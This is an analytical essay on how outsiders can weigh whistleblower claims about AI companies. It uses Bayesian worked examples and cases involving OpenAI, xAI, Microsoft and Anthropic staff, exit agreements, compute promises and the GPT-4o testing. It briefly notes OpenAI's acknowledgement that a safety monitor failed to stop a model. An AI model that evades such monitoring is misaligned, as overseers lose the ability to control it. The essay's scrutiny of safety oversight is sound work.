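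These cases can't show how often complaints are true, with or without a grudge, because the lists include only people whose reports succeeded. Suppose 300 of 900 complaints are true, and 100 of those 300 come from people with grudges. If 200 of the 600 false complaints also come from people with grudges, then 100 of the 300 complaints made with a grudge are true. That is the same one-in-three rate as for all complaints, so knowing about the grudge doesn't help an outsider judge whether a complaint is true. If 400 of the false complaints come from people with grudges, only 100 of the 500 complaints made with a grudge, or 20 percent, are true. An outsider can use successful reports to estimate how common grudges are among true complaints but not among false ones, and judging how much a grudge matters requires both.

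Ordinary reports look very different from famous ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker quote. The share of tips that earn awards doesn't show how many are true, because the commission pays only when a tip leads to a large penalty, often years later. The sample of famous reports is also small, mostly American, and ends in 2020, before most of the public complaints about frontier AI companies.

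### What "good faith" means

Laws and company policies often protect people who raise concerns in good faith. Some require only that the speaker have a reasonable belief, which is the standard US law sets for federal employees. Others also require that the speaker have no malice, so a person who reports out of malice can lose protection even if the report is accurate.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally required workers to make most disclosures in good faith, and in Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre (2004) the Court of Appeal held that this meant more than honest belief. Mrs Street had accused her manager of fraud. The tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed her allegations but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism, and she lost her case. Such a rule is unfair to the worker, and it also gives the employer's lawyers a reason to investigate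 her instead of her allegations.

Parliament changed the rule in 2013. Workers who make a disclosure in bad faith no longer lose protection, but a tribunal may cut their compensation by up to 25 percent. Parliament also required workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. In Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed (2017), the Court of Appeal held that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive. Nurmohamed, a director at a firm of estate agents, had complained that false accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including himself.

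Under Recital 32 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a person's motive for reporting is irrelevant to whether they get protection. They need reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, so deliberate falsehoods aren't protected but honest mistakes can be. The US has had a similar rule for federal employees since 2012, under which an employee's motive can't disqualify a disclosure from protection.

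OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern "needs to be further addressed". Staff who know that a report is false or misleading get no protection. The definition does not mention malice, although the company could object that an accurate but one-sided report is "misleading". The definition is slightly circular, because the policy defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that a product could cause harm. Anthropic's policy requires both a reasonable belief and the absence of malicious intent, so it is closer to British law before 2013.

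The table applies each test to three kinds of report, assuming that the report meets any other conditions for protection.

| Rule | Accurate report made mainly out of spite | Reasonable mistake, no spite | Deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK before 2013 | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| UK since 2013 | Protected, but with up to 25 percent less compensation | Protected | Not protected |
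| EU directive | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| US federal employees | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| OpenAI | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Anthropic | Doubtful, depending on how the company reads "malicious" | Protected | Not protected |

Some penalty for malice can be justified. An employee could withhold a true allegation for a year and then use it to win a pay dispute, and colleagues may be harmed in the meantime. The British compromise penalises that behaviour without making the employee choose between silence and her job. Anthropic could get most of the same benefit by limiting "malicious" to reports that the speaker knows to be false. When a company says that a critic did not act in good faith, outsiders should ask whether it means that the critic lied or acted out of spite, because a spiteful critic may still be right.

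### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the OpenAI team that Jan Leike co-led. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information. He gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. Colleagues and some of the leadership mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members, which annoyed the leadership, and human resources gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI fired him the following year, he said, someone told him that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. As for the leak, he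 said that he had shared a planning document about future safety measures with three outside researchers to get their comments, that he had removed the sensitive parts beforehand, and that such sharing was normal at the company.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including his account of an incident that it had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

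Both sides accept that he wrote the memo and that he raised concerns about security. His anger at losing his job can't explain the memo, because he wrote it months earlier. But it could well affect how he remembers the dismissal meeting, and only his word supports his claim about what someone told him there. He also had something to gain from attention, since he was publishing a long essay on AI and starting an investment firm. But he told Patel that he gave up close to a million dollars in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which makes greed a poor explanation for his speaking out. OpenAI also had a reason to deny that it fired him over the memo, because punishing an employee for warning the board would have embarrassed the company far more than punishing one for a leak.

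Nobody has proved publicly whether the memo caused the dismissal. The written warning, the dismissal record and evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who sent similar documents to outsiders would help a great deal to settle the question. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If the leak led to the investigation and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier, Aschenbrenner could have heard what he says he heard, and OpenAI could still regard the leak as the cause.

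The quality of OpenAI's security is a separate question from Aschenbrenner's motives. The New York Times reported that in early 2023 a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. That shows a weakness at the time. But according to OpenAI's reply, this incident happened before Aschenbrenner arrived, while the one he described came after his memo. Either there were two incidents or one of the accounts has the order wrong. The Times report therefore can't confirm that security was still inadequate when he complained.

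### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early engineer and later led the team that built research tools for training its chatbot, Grok. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County, California. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) lists five legal claims, including retaliation and wrongful termination. Kim says Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership.

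Kim's motives matter more for some of the lawsuit's allegations than for others. He says he warned that Grok lacked safeguards against discrimination and against helping people make weapons. There is public evidence about discrimination that doesn't depend on him, because Grok did compare itself to Hitler. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. To check the weapons claim, outsiders would need test results from the versions of Grok that Kim worked on.

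Kim also alleges that Ba tried to get around EU safety rules for the Grok Code 1 model by misrepresenting figures, until Musk stepped in. This is the most serious charge and one of the easiest to check, since it implies that there are two sets of figures and that Musk knew about the problem. Outsiders have only Kim's word, however, that Ba said "AI will kill us all anyway", and if he did, he may have been joking. The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit.

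Kim has a financial interest in winning. He is asking for damages, and BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a page advertising the law firm for similar cases, reports his claim that he lost equity when xAI dismissed him. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when the suit could do the most damage. About a week earlier, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had named him its president, so the publicity may help it too. All of these motives arose after he was fired. If his emails from 2024 and 2025 contain the warnings he describes, the lost equity can't have prompted those warnings. The Star reports that he says he asked xAI's executives about safety before he took the job.

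Ba's reason for firing Kim is harder to establish. Financial Express reports Kim's claim that Ba called him into his office and said they should "go [their] separate ways". A manager could say that to silence a critic, or to end a working relationship that had broken down for other reasons. The timing of the firing, before the presentation, supports Kim's account only if Ba knew about the presentation and hadn't already decided to dismiss him. Ba's friendly farewell post when he left xAI in February 2026 doesn't support either account.

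Kim repeated his main allegations in testimony to the New York City Council in October 2026. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that Kim also accused the company of pressing him to bypass safety features. Asked about the dismissal, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government relations at SpaceX, said, "I do not know about that incident." The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath.

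In her answer, Castillo Madrid didn't deny anything Kim said. She had probably heard of the lawsuit, which the press had covered for four months, but she could easily have known nothing about the dismissal itself, which happened before SpaceX took over xAI. Menin, a politician criticising an unpopular industry in front of reporters, was stating a belief about another person's state of mind. Her accusation needs evidence as much as Kim's does. Kang's report of 18 October mentions no ruling or settlement in the lawsuit, and Kim has yet to prove in court that xAI fired him for his warnings.

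## How much an insider's word should count

How far an insider's claim should move an outsider's opinion depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand and on the likelihood ratio of the testimony. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two in one multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

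Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 40 percent means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are those after. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, because there are no good measurements of how often staff at AI companies speak up, rightly or wrongly.

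### One witness, two witnesses and an echo

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company skipped a required safety test, and then an engineer there says that it did. The outsider guesses that she would say this with probability 0.6 if it were true, since some people who know such things keep quiet, and 0.2 if it were false, through a misunderstanding or out of spite. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

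Her reluctance to speak doesn't matter by itself. If the chances of hearing this from her were 0.06 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, the ratio would still be 3. The chance of hearing it if it were false matters more. If that chance is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the engineer's word raises the probability that the claim is true to only 50 percent. If it is 0.05, the probability rises to 89 percent.

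A second witness with the same habits contributes another factor of 3 if the two are independent, meaning that neither one's decision to speak affects what the other does. The combined ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 86 percent. But colleagues talk to each other. Suppose that half the time the second witness merely repeats whatever the engineer says, and otherwise he makes up his own mind. Once she has spoken, he joins in with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio for the pair is then

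$$\frac{0.6\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.6}=4,$$

and the probability is 73 percent. He has added 6 points instead of 19. If he always repeated her he would add nothing, and the same goes for ten news sites that all rely on one source.

### Where the starting figure comes from

Ordinary workplaces might provide a prior probability that an insider's report is correct, because employees there report misconduct through hotlines and somebody investigates. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations that use the firm's reporting systems. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct.

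| Reports in 2025 | Substantiated |
|---|---|
| All reports, median organisation | 44% |
| Named reporters, median organisation | 50% |
| Anonymous reporters, median organisation | 34% |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property, all organisations pooled | 83% |
| Product quality and safety, all organisations pooled | 69% |
| Retaliation, all organisations pooled | 16% |

These rates are useful against the idea that most complaints are noise, and the rate for product safety is strikingly high. It would be a mistake, though, to plug 44 percent into the formula as the prior and then multiply by 3 because an engineer has spoken. Every case in the data already has somebody who spoke, so that would count her report twice. If a typical report has a ratio of 3 and leaves the probability at 44 percent, the probability before anyone reported was about 21 percent. (The 40 percent used in this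 section is a round number, and its closeness to NAVEX's median is a coincidence.)

A more sensible approach is to start with a substantiation rate as the estimate for an ordinary report, then ask how the present one differs. For instance, the odds of substantiation are nearly twice as high for named reports, 50 percent of which are substantiated, as for anonymous ones, at 34 percent. Investigators can ask more questions of someone they can identify, and the two groups may report different kinds of things, so the difference doesn't prove that giving a name makes people more truthful.

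Even used this way, the rates transfer poorly to AI companies. They vary widely around the median, from 8 to 83 percent across the middle 80 percent of organisations. Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes that the sample includes only organisations with ten or more reports in the year. NAVEX also leaves out cases closed for "insufficient information", which is how many public claims about frontier AI would be closed if an outsider had to investigate them. The median organisation closed its cases in 28 days, which is realistic for a missing guard rail or a false expense claim but too short to determine whether a company is on course to lose control of its models.

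The organisation that receives a report usually also decides whether it is true. That may matter little when the report is about a broken machine, but it matters a lot for retaliation, where the accused is often a manager. On its own, the fact that 16 percent of retaliation complaints are upheld could mean that most are mistaken, that they are hard to prove, or that companies tend to clear themselves.

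A company's own record is probably a better guide to the prior. OpenAI has acknowledged that a monitor failed to stop a model, so a new claim of the same kind about OpenAI deserves a higher prior than before. Without such a record, an outsider can try several priors and see whether the choice matters. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior of 20 percent becomes 43 percent and a prior of 60 percent becomes 82 percent. Both would justify asking for the test results, so an outsider who is only deciding whether to ask for them doesn't need to settle on a prior.

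### What makes testimony stronger

Testimony should count for more when it would be harder to produce if the claim were false. First-hand access makes false testimony less likely because it avoids the errors that each retelling can introduce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. As worded, he was relaying what other people believed a different company had done. An engineer who ran the tests, or looked for them and found none, would have been a much stronger witness.

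An insider's access also has to bear on the question in dispute. Suchir Balaji worked as a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years and left because he had concluded that it was breaking copyright law when it trained its models. He was well placed to know what data OpenAI used, but his job gave him no advantage in judging whether the use was lawful. OpenAI replied that it trains on publicly available data in a way that fair use law protects, and Meyer notes that plenty of copyright lawyers think the companies' defence should succeed.

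Specific details make an insider's claim more credible if someone can check them. A date, a model name and the name of the missing test give the company an easy way to refute a false story, so a liar has reason to stay vague. A liar can invent details that nobody can check, such as an executive's tone, without that risk.

A record made at the time, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo, is stronger evidence than a memory because a later quarrel can't have influenced it. The record can still be wrong. For example, an engineer might have noted that nobody had run a test when another team had run it without telling her.

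Confirmation counts most when it comes from someone who would rather the claim were false. OpenAI's admission about its monitor is therefore very strong evidence. For the same reason, a critic's statement that a company passed a test deserves more weight than the company's own.

### Personal cost and Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

People also tend to believe someone who has given something up to speak. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AI more capable than humans. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, and he expected to lose his equity as a result, worth about $2 million according to TIME.

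Kokotajlo described the decision in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. He estimated that the equity would have been about 85 percent of his family's net worth. When someone asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up, so the equity was worth between five and six times everything else they owned. The loss he expected when he refused is what matters for judging his sincerity, whether or not OpenAI would eventually have taken the equity.

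A sacrifice on that scale makes it very hard to believe that he was lying for gain, but it does much less to show that he was right. Suppose that the 0.2 chance of hearing a false claim consists of 0.1 for lies and 0.1 for honest mistakes. A heavy personal sacrifice might rule out lies, which would raise the ratio from 3 to 0.6/0.1 = 6 and the probability from 67 to 80 percent. An even larger sacrifice would leave the ratio at 6, because sincere people who are mistaken will make it as readily as sincere people who are right. Only evidence about the company itself can raise the probability further.

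Kokotajlo at first made no claim for his sacrifice to support. He wrote in the same discussion that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. A few weeks later he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. The forfeited equity is excellent evidence that he believed this. To judge whether OpenAI was in fact reckless, an outsider needs to know what he saw there, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited how much of that he could tell.

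The same distinction applies to people who give up less money or speak about other subjects. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left Anthropic. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho warned his old colleagues that the leading AI companies were overvalued, although he held about $700,000 of shares that he couldn't yet sell, according to Fortune (2026). He was arguing against his own financial interest, which is a good reason to think he meant it. But he had no obvious expertise in share prices, and his posts would cost him money only if they moved the market.

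### Silence, and OpenAI's exit agreements

If insiders would probably have spoken up about a problem, their silence is evidence that there isn't one. Take the same prior of 40 percent, and suppose the probability that at least one of the people in a position to know would speak publicly is 0.8 if there is a problem and 0.1 if there isn't. The probability of silence is then 0.2 if there is a problem and 0.9 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability of a problem to 13 percent. This is strong reassurance, but it assumes that the insiders were free to speak.

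In May 2024 it emerged that many former OpenAI staff were not free to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that it banned them from criticising the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that a ban this broad would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

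Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never used the clause against anyone and that he had not known about it, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He added that the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that worried former employees could contact him.

A few days later Vox published documents that, according to Business Insider, included incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the clause had been in place since 2019 and that the long delay in catching it was "on me". But Kwon himself had signed a separation letter that required people to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Vox quoted the letter, and Hasnain's website reproduces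 it. Vox also reported that when one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could be barred from selling it.

The documents and Kwon's admission leave no real doubt that the clause existed. Whether Altman knew about it is less certain. His signature should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious, but chief executives sign a lot of incorporation papers without reading every passage, so it would be fairly likely even if he didn't know. His statement that OpenAI never used the clause may well be true, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the company never has to take equity from people who stay quiet for fear of losing it.

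OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. On 4 June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They described risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction and asked for protection when raising such concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI had already set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

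Platformer complained that the letter lacked detail and that its signatories hadn't connected their fears to particular products or decisions. It suggested that their agreements might have forbidden them to say more. But an outsider would also expect a vague letter from people who had no specific failure to report and simply disagreed with their employers about risk. The letter therefore does little to show that OpenAI had skipped any particular safeguard. It is much better evidence on whether staff felt able to speak, since the signatories knew that first-hand and documents supported them. Even so, a single letter signed by thirteen people is weaker evidence than thirteen separate accounts would be.

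The dispute then reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Kohn (2024) says in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his law firm filed a complaint for "one or more employees or former employees", alleging that OpenAI's agreements violated the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that protects people who report to the SEC. The complaint also asked the SEC to investigate any misconduct the agreements might have kept staff from disclosing. A follow-up letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, became public later that month, and ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Outsiders can't tell from "one or more" whether to count one witness or several, but it hardly matters in this case because the complaint was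 about the wording of contracts that anyone with a copy could read.

Senator Charles Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements and for how many times since 2023 employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). That number would help outsiders interpret employees' silence. If many employees had asked and OpenAI had refused, the lack of public complaints would mean very little.

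OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Kwon wrote to senators that OpenAI would not enforce existing terms, except where the company and the employee had agreed not to disparage each other, NDTV (2024) reports. Bullock and Arnold object that the promise didn't change the law, so another AI company could still offer its staff similar terms. They think a court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could be enough to keep people quiet.

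Now suppose that agreements like these cut the chance that anyone speaks to 0.2 if there is a problem and 0.05 if there isn't. The probability of silence is then 0.8 with a problem and 0.95 without one, a ratio of about 0.84, so silence lowers the probability of a problem only from 40 to 36 percent. An outsider who was reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 should therefore have discounted most of that reassurance after reading about the agreements, even though Vox's report didn't cover how OpenAI tested its models.

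Secret agreements also affect companies that don't have them, because outsiders don't know which companies do. If an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a company's staff are gagged, silence lowers the probability of a problem to about 26 percent. A careful company that has never restricted anyone therefore gets less credit for its employees' silence than it deserves. Someone in the LessWrong discussion proposed that people publicly list the non-disclosure agreements they have signed and roughly what each one covers. This would help, but people couldn't list an agreement that forbids them to mention it. Another participant defended ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect particular information, and thought that secret promises not to criticise were much worse. That seems right, because someone who can't reveal a model's design can still say that the company is careless,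 so outsiders can infer something from that person's silence.

### Leavers are not a random sample

Gags keep outsiders from hearing enough, but what outsiders do hear probably overstates how worried insiders are, because the people who leave and speak are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay. Meyer reports that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. These were the people who knew most, and some left because they had lost confidence in the company, but the number alone doesn't show how many of the whole group were worried.

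Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and 30 of them think it is reckless. If 80 percent of those 30 leave and 20 percent of the others do, 38 people leave, and 24 of them (63 percent) think the company is reckless. Only 6 of the 62 who stay (about 10 percent) agree. A journalist who interviews the people who left will therefore find this view about twice as common as it was on the original team. An executive who surveys the remaining staff will find it only a third as common, and the company can honestly report that its safety team is happy with its direction.

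People also leave for reasons that have little to do with safety, or for several reasons at once. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. These moves are consistent with worry about OpenAI, but they may also have benefited the three men, so they are much weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up most of one's wealth. Miles Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy staff above and around him, and Meyer suggests that losing his economics team may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage hadn't said so, and Meyer got no immediate reply when he asked. OpenAI offered to support Brundage's later work with funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

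A complaint is also weaker evidence at a larger company. Suppose each person who could know about a problem would complain publicly with probability 2 percent if the problem were real and 0.5 percent if it weren't. If 50 people could know, the chance that at least one complains is 64 percent with a real problem and 22 percent without one. The ratio is about 2.9, nearly as high as the single engineer's. If 500 people could know, the chances are almost 100 percent and 92 percent, and the ratio is barely above 1. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from the mere fact that somebody at a company that large has complained.

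The number of complaints is still informative. Among 500 people, we would expect about ten complaints if the problem were real and two or three if it weren't, provided that people speak independently. An outsider should therefore ask how many people had the relevant access and how many of them agree, and should try to include some who stayed. Colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's warning, which is evidence that leavers can't supply, though they had surely discussed it with him and so may not have judged it independently. Current employees have reasons to be reassuring, so a leaver's account of a specific event deserves more weight when a current employee confirms it than when another leaver does.

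## Checking a claim against written promises and records

An outsider can sometimes check a claim without deciding how far to trust the person who made it. If the company published a promise on the subject, or if its ordinary work leaves records, the claim can be compared with those documents. The check has five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "OpenAI starved its safety researchers" has no clear test, but "by May 2024 OpenAI had given the team less computing power than it promised in July 2023" does.
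2. Find the promise or rule in the version that was in force on the date in question. Companies revise these texts often. Anthropic, for example, dropped a pledge to pause development in February 2026, so a critic can't use the old text against a later decision.
3. List the records that would exist if the claim were true, and those that would exist if it were false. A request for more time leaves a message, and a test leaves a dated log.
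4. Compare the company's reply with the claim, one statement at a time, and note what the company denies, what it accepts and what it leaves alone. An omission isn't an admission, because lawyers often advise companies to say little, but it suggests what to ask next.
5. Write down what remains unknown and who could settle it.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Claims about a product that anyone can use are the easiest to check. On 6 March 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer. This Microsoft tool used an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. CNBC reported that Jones, who didn't work on the tool, had been testing it in his own time since December. He said it produced violent and sexual images that users hadn't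 asked for. He wrote that the words "car accident" alone sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and to change the Android app's rating, which presented it as suitable for all ages.

CNBC's reporters tried the tool themselves and got the same kinds of images, so Jones's motives and access hardly matter for this part of the complaint. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had channels for raising them, without denying that the tool made the images. Two days later, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking some of the prompts, including "pro choice", but that "car accident" still produced gory scenes.

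The reporters' success shows that the fault existed but not how common it was. If a tool produces a harmful image in a fraction $q$ of attempts, the chance that a reporter sees at least one in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a fault appears 2 percent of the time, a reporter who makes 50 attempts has about a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and so would miss it more than a third of the time. Failing to reproduce a rare fault is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and weaker still if the company has since changed the product. Insiders who want outsiders to check a claim like this should keep the prompts, images and dates. Outsiders should report how many times they tried as well as what they found.

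Jones also said that he had reported the problem inside Microsoft in December, that the company had declined to withdraw the tool, and that its lawyers had told him to delete a public letter about the underlying model. Reporters couldn't check these claims by prompting the tool; they would need the emails. Because he was right about the pictures, his account of what the lawyers told him is somewhat more credible, but only somewhat. Neither the commission nor Microsoft's board has published a finding on his letters.

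### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superintelligent systems. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. "Compute" here means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. In that statement he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise. Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that accusation from interviews with about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team's total budget never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said that senior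 managers routinely turned down the team's requests and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals.

One of them also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and they suggested several possible schedules. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker estimate that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The table compares that estimate with each schedule.

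| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year | Would 1 to 2 percent be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of the four years | 20 percent | No |
| 5 percent a year for four years | 5 percent | No |
| 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, and most of it in the fourth | 1 to 2 percent | Yes, so far |

The estimate may also use a different base from the promise, which referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of all the compute OpenAI had later, and that total was double the July 2023 amount, the team received 2 to 4 percent of the promised base, which is still short of the first two schedules.

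The quarterly budgets, refused requests and logs of chip use would settle how much compute OpenAI delivered, but not what the promise meant. An outsider who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year can't be more than 90 percent sure of a breach by May 2024, even with all of these records. A memo from 2023 that defined the 20 percent would help more. If no such memo exists, OpenAI had no way to tell whether it was keeping its promise.

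Kahn's sources were in a good position to know what the team received and which requests managers refused. They may have known less about how much compute the whole company had secured, but only a very large error there could turn 2 percent into 20. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the board dispute of November 2023, and one said it had been there from the start. That disagreement affects the explanation for the shortage, but all six reported one.

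OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theory about future ones. In the parts of the reply that Kahn reports, they did not deny the shortage or mention the 20 percent.

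OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people that month and moved its members to other groups. This makes it hard to believe that the company was saving most of the compute for the team's fourth year. But OpenAI could argue that it had promised the compute to the research rather than to one team, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Keeping the promise late would also take a much smaller share of OpenAI's capacity. If that capacity tripled every year, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 would be about 0.7 percent of what it had three years later.

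So OpenAI very probably gave the team much less than an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected. Whether it broke the promise as worded depends on a definition it has never published. It could settle most of the question by publishing that definition and the amount spent so far.

### The GPT-4o tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One of the Post's sources said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Other sources put the testing at nine days, which may be the same five working days counted with the weekends on either side.

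The rule in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. It set no minimum number of days for testing, so a one-week test didn't by itself violate the framework. But it allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. A more useful claim would be that rushed testing led OpenAI to release a model above that limit.

The Wall Street Journal reported something close to this in September 2024. People familiar with the project told the paper that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe. But OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium in the system card it published that August, and the framework allowed that rating. To find out who is right, an outsider would need the later analysis, its date, and the score OpenAI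 had set as its limit before the test.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She denied that the tests were poor, but not that they took a week. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the schedule had been squeezed and that this wasn't the best way to do it, but that the team hadn't skimped on the tests.

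The claim reappeared in a lawsuit that Florida filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for allegedly hiding the risks of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time. It also quotes the Preparedness team's admission that the process was "squeezed", but the passage in Fox Business doesn't include the statement that the team hadn't skimped.

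The Florida Attorney General's complaint adds little to the newspaper evidence. Apart from those about public statements, its allegations are all made "upon information and belief", which means the office thinks they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. The quotations about the squeezed schedule match the Post's reporting from 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had already made nearly the same allegation about Altman in their own lawsuit in August 2025. An outsider shouldn't count the newspaper and the two complaints as three independent sources. The lawsuits could still produce new evidence, because the plaintiffs can demand the test logs and any messages in which staff asked for more time.

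Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI can slow down its releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its questions had delayed releases at other times. But the board created the committee on 28 May 2024, 15 days after GPT-4o's launch, so Kolter's testimony can't show that the launch was careful.

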